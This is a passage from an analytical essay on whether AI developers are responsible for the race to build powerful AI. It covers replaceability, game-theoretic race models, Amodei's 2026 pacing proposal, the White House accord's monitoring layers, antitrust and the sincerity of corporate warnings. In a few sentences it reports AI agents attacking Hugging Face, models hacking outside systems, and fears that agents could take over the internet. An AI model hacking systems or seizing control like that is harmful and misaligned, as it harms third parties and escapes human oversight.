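| The labs fill all three jobs, the last one with Dan | 72.9% | 30 |
| Average | | 49 |

Ben and Cara do the same amount of work whichever lab employs them, so Ana's effect depends on whether somebody new joins the industry in her place and how good that person is. Even though the first lab has a 90% chance of replacing her with someone almost as good, about half of her work would not have happened without her. If there were plenty of newcomers as good as Ana, that share would be close to zero. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

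### Shooting someone who is about to die anyway

In another example from 80,000 Hours, a hitman is about to shoot somebody, and you shoot the victim just before he does. The victim would have died anyway, at almost the same moment and in the same way, but most people would still call your act murder. So an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference to what happens.

Unlike someone who shoots a person, AI developers don't intend to kill anybody and hope that nobody will die. But "someone else would have done it" is also a bad excuse for endangering people without meaning to kill them. A man who races his car through a crowded street can't excuse himself by saying that another racer was right behind him. He had no right to put those people in danger, even if the other driver was about to do the same.

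A developer that claims to be safer than its competitors is comparing itself to Jim, who shoots one person so that 19 others will live, rather than to the second gunman. If joining the race lowers the total risk by a lot, the hitman example is no objection to it. But Jim can see the 19 prisoners and knows what will happen to them, while a developer has to rely on its own estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals. If that estimate is wrong, the developer has only added to the danger.

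Complicity may also explain what is wrong with joining in. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people who intentionally do their part in a shared project all count as having done what the group does. If two friends go on a picnic and one ruins a flower bed with the blanket, the other also owes the gardener some kind of apology, even if she was fetching the drinks at the time. This view fits the staff of an AI lab better than it fits motorists, who have no shared project.

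Nefsky doubts that complicity alone can explain why taking part is wrong. The friend with the drinks owes an apology, but she did nothing wrong. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that in cases of collective harm, we must first explain how one person's act could affect the outcome. For people who work on AI, the incomplete chain of replacements is at least part of that explanation.

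### An engineer, a founder and an investor

An engineer who joins a large lab has the strongest case for saying that someone else would do the work, because the lab has many other applicants and few people will notice if she refuses. But if the stakes are as high as many people in the industry believe, this excuses her only if almost all the harm she contributes would have happened without her. Suppose a lab with 5,000 staff raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. That is 82 million deaths on average, or 16,400 for each member of staff. The engineer's share falls to 8,200 if half of those deaths would have happened without her, and to 164 if 99% would have.

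If the lab instead lowers the risk by one percentage point, the same calculation has her saving 8,200 lives on average. So whether the lab makes the world safer or more dangerous matters more than whether she is replaceable. Her role there matters too, because her share of the lab's effect will be far from average if she works on security or is one of the few people who could find a new way to train models.

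A founder is much harder to replace. An existing lab has a list of applicants for each job, but nobody was waiting to start Safe Superintelligence if Ilya Sutskever had decided not to. Some of the resources a founder brings together would have gone into AI anyway. If a new company raises $10 billion, and half of it would otherwise have gone to other frontier labs, it adds $5 billion to the race. OpenAI's founders were probably harder to replace in 2015 than someone who starts a lab today.

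A founder who argues that a new company will make AI safer is claiming that the company will make a large difference, so the founder can't also use the excuse that someone else would build the same thing anyway.

How replaceable an investor is depends on how much others want to invest. Suppose a lab wants to raise $10 billion and investors offer it $15 billion. If one of them withdraws an offer of $1 billion, the lab can still raise the full amount. If the offers had totalled only $10.5 billion, the same withdrawal would leave the lab $500 million short. Microsoft was closer to the second case when it first considered investing in OpenAI, since even its own staff were sceptical. It also had data centres, which most investors don't.

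An investor can increase the total funding for frontier AI even when a lab has more offers than it needs. Someone who puts $1 billion into a lab's $10 billion funding round displaces another investor, who may put $1 billion into a rival lab instead. If the first investor had bought farmland, total investment in frontier AI could have been $1 billion lower. Buying a few shares on the stock market has far less effect, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the company.

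The excuse is therefore weakest for founders, early investors and scientists with unusual ideas. Altman, Musk and Hinton all used a version of it, though they were among the hardest people in the field to replace.

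## Does competition force developers to race?

Founders who are hard to replace often also say that their competitors leave them no choice but to carry on. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors, while its rivals build the same dangerous system slightly later. If every company reasons this way, they could all race towards something none of them wants.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when competition would force developers to race. That depends on how much they fear a catastrophe compared with losing, and on what they know about one another.

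### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In this made-up example, two equally capable labs must each choose to pace or race. Winning is worth 100 to a lab and losing is worth nothing. If both labs make the same choice, they have equal chances of winning, but a lab that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If either lab races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, in which neither lab wins and each loses 100. The table gives one lab's average result, followed by the other's.

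| | They pace | They race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We pace | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| We race | 60, −20 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing, whether the other paces (60 instead of 50) or races (20 instead of −20). So both race and get 20 each, although they would get 50 each if both paced.

Now suppose a catastrophe would cost each lab 200 instead of 100, and nothing else changes.

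| | They pace | They race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We pace | 50, 50 | −40, 40 |
| We race | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though any of them could catch a hare alone. Each lab should pace if the other paces and race if the other races. Both labs pacing and both labs racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once a catastrophe would lower each lab's payoff by more than 150.

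In a prisoner's dilemma that the labs play only once, a promise to pace is worthless unless somebody can punish a lab for breaking it. In a stag hunt, the labs only need enough confidence in each other. The required confidence can still be high. In this example, a lab should pace only if it is at least 80% sure that its rivals will. If it has five rivals, any of which could win by racing, and each is independently 90% likely to pace, there is only a 59% chance that all five will.

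Martin writes that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. But a company that would slow down given that assurance is in a stag hunt, because in a true prisoner's dilemma it would race even if it were sure the other would slow down.

### A race that the least careful team can win

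The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

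A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The paper calls *e* enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The spread μ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions gains a team one point, so if μ is 10, capability will usually still decide the race.

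Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Then all teams are in the same position, and we can look for a level of safety that none of them would want to change.

1. If every team chooses *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
3. Winning is worth *s* on average, and letting another team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the better chance of winning is worth ε × *se*/μ.
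4. The team is now ε more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which it would have done 1/*n* of the time anyway. This costs it ε/*n*.
5. The gain and the cost are equal when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*).

If μ/(*ne*) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

| μ | *e* | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | *s* = 0.5, risk 50% | *s* = 0.2, risk 80% |
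| 1 | 0.5 | *s* = 1, no risk | *s* = 0.4, risk 60% |
| 2 | 1 | *s* = 1, no risk | *s* = 0.4, risk 60% |
| 4 | 1 | *s* = 1, no risk | *s* = 0.8, risk 20% |

In the first row, a third team would raise the risk from 50% to 67%. This only partly counts against the argument that careful people should start their own lab, because the model assumes that every team wants the same things and that a newcomer is never more careful than the rest. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge or to build trust.

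Whether competition leads to recklessness in the model depends heavily on *e*, though the model is often cited as showing that it does. If winning is worth 100 to a team, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −900, then *e* is 0.1. When μ is 1, five teams take every precaution if *e* is 0.2 or less, so developers who feared a disaster far more than losing would not race under those conditions. They might race if cutting corners mattered more than skill, because a low enough μ makes even a small *e* dangerous.

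### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anybody's capability. For μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

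When the teams know everything, the most capable team wins, but the second team limits how careful it can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level can be at most Δ/*e*. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The closer the race, the less careful the winner can be. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join.

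Teams that know nothing can't tell when a race is close, so they choose a safety level that is sensible on average. AI companies are much closer to the bottom row of the table, since anyone can test their released models and the leading ones are similar in capability.

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and never see how the others respond. Real companies can watch a rival for months, so they can also use information about that rival to change course.

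### When companies can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, slower than full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. The firms care only about profit, and no government intervenes.

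Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so two identical pairs of firms could behave in opposite ways depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

In the pacing equilibrium, two equally advanced firms move forward together at the speed of safety research. If one gets ahead, the other races until it catches up. A firm that races ahead therefore gains only a temporary lead and puts its future profits at risk.

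Suppose, for illustration, that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half of full speed, so pacing makes them grow by 5%. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing is constant, both firms are better off pacing only if that risk is more than about 5%. At 3% they would prefer to race, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 26%. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

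Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But even if safety research moved almost as fast as AI development, racing could remain an equilibrium, so funding more of it might not be enough by itself to prevent a race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for months before anyone sees it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot respond to one another, so they may be safer not knowing that they are in a close race. But companies that are trying to cooperate need information to check that their rivals are keeping to the same pace.

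### When countries would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two self-interested rival states. Each can race to superintelligence, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it as safe as possible. The best choice depends on how far ahead the leading state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the technology is, and how bad it would be to lose control of it. The paper finds that the states can be in any of four situations.

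| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both prefer a joint pause but fear being exploited |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The follower sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
| Preemption | Both race | They are nearly level and fear losing to each other more than catastrophe |

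The prisoner's dilemma is one form of Preemption, and Trust is a stag hunt. A state is no longer in Preemption if it thinks losing control of superintelligence would be much worse than losing to its rival. A smaller advantage for the winner and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also make a pause more likely.

This is a good answer to the claim that self-interest always makes countries race. It doesn't show that the United States and China want to pause, and Roussel and colleagues say the conditions for a moratorium currently seem limited. They argue that those conditions are improving because fear of AI is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. But the outcome in the model depends on how much the two governments fear losing control, and the American public may be more worried than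 its president. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute has called for a ban on superintelligence, is a co-author of the paper.

The model also limits each state to two choices. A real government could restrict the most dangerous research and let the rest continue, which might be easier to accept than a full pause but harder to check.

### An AI race with 338 players

These models assume that people calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Each choice also earned points immediately, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the amounts.

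| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they were tied. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race kept their points and faced no risk.

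Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices, but found no measurable effect.

Across 2,888 decisions, the rival's previous choice was the strongest predictor of what a player chose next. In the fullest analyses, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8 or 1.9. This fits a stag hunt, where people should do what they expect the other side to do, but it also fits simple retaliation.

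The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risks. In another version, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

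The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each gets 59 points on average. A player who chooses Unsafe once, while the rival stays Safe, wins the whole prize and faces only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player averages about 103 points when the maximum is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, far more than by always choosing Safe.

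The experiment also left out what people fear most about AI, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. We can learn something from it about how people respond to a competitor, but little about whether they would race if losing control could kill both players. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. The models' strategies differed widely, and some models could recite the rules but not keep track of the race.

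### From pausing alone to pausing together

Anthropic's policies have moved in the direction that models of an AI race would predict for a company that doesn't trust its rivals. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop scaling up its AI systems if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. The February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals didn't.

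A company that always holds back will lose in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, an unconditional promise to hold back can be useful because it gives the others a reason to do the same. The revision was more realistic about what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it gave competitors less reason to expect restraint.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI has never done so, and it could always say that no rival was careful enough or close enough.

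Amodei proposed pacing on 12 September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. His plan had three steps:

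1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed by itself only to the first step. That step would not slow anyone down directly, but it would help with the problem of secrecy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because evaluators inside a company could see models that competitors can't. Their reports might give other companies enough confidence to pace in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei compares the evaluators to banking regulators, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those regulators'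 findings have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

### How the others replied

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival labs endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

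Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that OpenAI also committed to accepting embedded evaluators. This commitment is better evidence for Amodei's race to the top than general praise would have been. Altman said progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and that the tradeoff would be worth it. Musk had suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, since they understand the technology and have a reason to keep one another honest. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body to test models.

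None of the developers offered to slow down by a specific amount if the others did the same. An offer such as "we will not start a larger training run until March if you don't either" would have been much easier for a competitor to accept or refuse.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies faced "significant liability" if they caused harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces were enough. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this view some support, since firms that care only about profit can choose to pace themselves, but only if a disaster is likely enough to threaten their own profits. Zuckerberg's refusal also gave the other companies a reason to doubt that everyone would pace themselves.

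The White House was not interested in slowing down either. Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he did not want to give up America's edge over China.

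David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they wanted rules that favoured them or hoped to influence the election. Their failure to slow down would not be enough to prove this. In a stag hunt, where each player gains from cooperating only if the others do too, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down still has a good reason not to go first. But the dare is a reasonable test of how much the companies would give up, because a company can usually slow down a little without losing its place at the frontier.

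### The law against agreeing to slow down

Even companies that trusted each other might not be allowed to agree to slow down. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to delay better products could easily fall under that ban. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

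Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society said that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. In 1969 the government sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements about technology, because companies can use them to avoid expensive improvements.

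Public offers also carry some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the advertising company Valassis, whose chief executive had used an investor call to suggest how Valassis and a rival could end a price war. A chief executive who publicly told rivals "we will slow down if you do" might worry about a similar complaint, although safety would be a much better reason than higher prices.

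In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without waiting for better leadership in Washington. Their concern is valid because an exemption that let a few companies agree on how fast to release models could also help them keep prices high and newcomers out. A narrow exemption for safety limits, supervised by the government, would reduce that danger compared with a general one.

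Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own. It also doesn't usually forbid competitors to watch each other and independently choose to be cautious, which is how firms pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But antitrust law does make it harder for competitors to make definite promises to each other, and companies that distrust each other need those promises most. The government could remove much of this difficulty by imposing limits on development itself, or by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between competitors and protects them from antitrust claims.

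### The accord and the months that followed

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a committee of the board responsible for fixing any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

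Zuckerberg and Huang signed the same accord as Amodei, and regular meetings could build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

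OpenAI held its developer conference on the same day and launched a personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. The launches show that OpenAI's commitment to pacing had not stopped it from competing for customers, but it may still have kept that commitment, because a company can release products while it slows work on its next model.

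On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law for frontier AI. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include measures to control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators and had taken other first steps towards following the proposed rules voluntarily, and that it hoped to formalise these steps over time.

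A law would bind every American developer, so a careful company would no longer have to fear that a less careful American rival would overtake it. The companies also would not need an agreement among themselves that might break antitrust law. But an American law would not bind China, and Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead, which was about eight months in the spring. The law would also have to pass Congress, which *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described in September as divided and inactive on AI.

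## Do the companies mean what they say?

Members of Congress will have to decide whether they believe Amodei before they pass a law like the one he outlined. Many people don't believe him. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a statement saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). One signatory, the programmer Robert O'Callahan, complained in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that some people always look for ulterior motives behind such calls. He wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and that the critics might be afraid, because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant it. But a friend's word is weak evidence of sincerity, and O'Callahan was also guessing at his critics' motives.

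There are four common explanations of why a company would warn the public about its own product.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
| --- | --- |
| Sincere fear | The leaders were afraid before they could profit from saying so, experts with no stake agree with them, and the companies sometimes give up money for safety |
| Advertising | The companies with the most AI to sell warn the loudest, and they stop if the warnings put off customers or investors |
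| Distraction | The warnings draw lawmakers and journalists away from present harms, such as plagiarism and fake images |
| Shutting out competitors | The companies lobby for binding rules that large developers can afford and small ones can't |

A company's warnings about AI can be both sincere and self-serving. A founder who is afraid of AI may notice that fear attracts investors, and a company that wants safety rules may still lobby for the ones that suit it. It is therefore easier to show that the warnings are not just a sales pitch than to show that commercial interests don't influence them.

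### What the founders said before they had companies

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the leaders of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies to promote. Sam Altman, for example, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" at the start of a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, ten months before OpenAI's launch. That June he said in an interview that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. According to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, he also said that if he were President Obama he might spend $100 billion on AI safety. The February post is better evidence of sincerity than the interview, because by June he had already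 suggested an AI lab to Musk.

Alexander's evidence about Dario Amodei goes back further, to a meeting on 27 October 2013 that Amodei spent discussing how AI might destroy the world. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time. He was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, according to a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI (MIRI, 2014).

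But Amodei was much less worried then than he is now. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he argues with the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and then becomes powerful enough to cover everything with smiley faces instead. Amodei thought this would be "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would misunderstand the world and fail before they could threaten anyone, so whether an AI is safe might be somewhat correlated with whether it works at all. Yudkowsky answered that a safe AI does have to work, but an unsafe one can work too.

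By 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit with no shares to sell, Amodei was more concerned. He told a podcast that he mainly worked on safety at OpenAI, and Alexander reports that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He wanted them to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026. But he was fairly calm about the research itself. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a talk that July, reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helped with present problems, and that people could do it like any other work in machine learning.

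Alexander is right that Altman and Amodei did not invent the danger to sell ChatGPT or Claude, but "exact same" is an exaggeration in Amodei's case. His fear grew over several years as AI improved, as we would expect of someone who was paying attention. We can't tell from his early statements why he speaks about it now, since a person can hold a belief for good reasons and later find it useful.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, also found that Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly because he had a reputation as a "doomer". This change is hard to explain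 if their warnings were advertising, because they should then have warned more as they had more AI to sell. Lovely suggests that they were under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he accepts that their optimism may be sincere.

In September 2026 both companies became much gloomier again while preparing to sell shares. AI stocks fell when they called for a slowdown, which makes the timing less suspicious than it might look. But Anthropic's share sale still went very well two months later, so the warnings can't have done it much lasting damage.

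### Researchers with no product to sell

Concern about AI is also common among researchers outside the companies, who should be less worried than those inside if the danger were a marketing idea. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted more emphasis on safety research.

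A researcher who answered 10% thought such a disaster probably wouldn't happen, and the question covered a permanent loss of power as well as extinction. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to fill in the survey. By 2024, researchers had heard the companies' warnings, so their answers were not fully independent of them. But Grace had asked a similar question in 2016, before OpenAI had ChatGPT to advertise, and the median answer was already a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

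The advertising theory also doesn't fit the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, left Google to say so. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, turned to activism the same year. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander describes Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated with any major AI company, but that was true of Hinton only after he resigned.

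The survey is the best evidence that the companies didn't make the danger up. So many independent researchers share the worry that we don't need a special explanation for why people at OpenAI and Anthropic have it too. The companies may still exploit that worry.

### The technology companies that play the danger down

Lovely tested the advertising theory by looking up what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all had benefited greatly from the AI boom. If warnings were good for business, these companies should have been giving them.

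Elon Musk was the only current leader of a big tech company to say explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, so it did not need to frighten people about AI to grow.

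This shows that fear isn't necessary to sell AI, but a sales technique can help one company and hurt another. Amazon already had customers and a famous name, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that a new kind of product would change the world. One of Lovely's readers similarly suggested that the companies' statements might reflect different market strategies. Meta gave its models away, for example, so a warning that open models were dangerous would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI.

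Some warnings do work as advertisements. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, it also told customers how capable Astra was. Advertising is a much poorer explanation for a warning that the company can't control what it is building, because even a business that wants an AI that can break into computers doesn't want one that might do so without being asked.

Lovely also describes a 2014 meeting that counts against the distraction theory. Zuckerberg invited Musk and tried to get him to tone down his warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with their sudden push into AI. He evidently expected talk of extinction to attract lawmakers' attention rather than divert it.

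The distraction theory made more sense in 2023, when companies warned about hypothetical disasters while people were already complaining about plagiarism. In 2026 the two kinds of harm began to overlap. The attack on Hugging Face was both an actual crime against another company and one of the main reasons for the new warnings. A proper test of the theory would compare how much attention journalists and lawmakers gave to present harms before and after the companies' warnings. Even then, a drop in attention would show only the effect of the warnings, not that anyone had planned it.

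### What the companies do when lawmakers act

Lobbying is the strongest evidence against taking the companies at their word. The year after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States at binding safety rules for powerful models. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and Lovely blames the veto on pressure from politicians and the industry.

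OpenAI replied that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Lovely thinks few of the arguments against the bill are sound. OpenAI's position was at least consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But a company that believed the danger was urgent might have accepted a state law until Congress passed a federal one, which it still has not done.

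The fight over SB 1047 also counts against the theory that companies warn about AI to shut out competitors. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared nearly all small developers. OpenAI and Google opposed it, even though it was a good opportunity to get rules that only rich companies could afford. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although xAI would have had to comply. Anthropic and xAI, whose leaders had warned most persistently about AI, were therefore more favourable to the bill than Meta, whose leader had dismissed the danger. OpenAI didn't fit this pattern, because its leader had also warned about AI but the company opposed the bill.

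In September 2026 the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of the same contradiction. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. According to Axios, OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company did not yet have such a policy and called this "the big issue".

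That doesn't answer Bores's complaint about audits. Within days, OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so it can hardly object to outside scrutiny itself, though it may have had good objections to how particular bills were written. A voluntary arrangement differs from a legal requirement mainly in that the company can end it when it becomes inconvenient. A company that was sure it would never want to end the arrangement would lose little by accepting the requirement.

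### Whether pacing would mostly help the leader

Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the pacing plan would benefit Anthropic, which he regards as the current leader of the race. Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the kind of testing Anthropic already does, so the new rules would burden its rivals more. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

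But a company that was sincerely afraid would behave in much the same way. If it believed testing was vital, it would already be doing it and would want its rivals to do it too. To separate the two explanations, we would need to see whether Anthropic supported a rule that made the world safer but burdened it more than its competitors. One candidate, which Karpf mentions, is stricter liability. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has said that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. If Anthropic campaigned for that, its support would be much harder to explain as self-interest.

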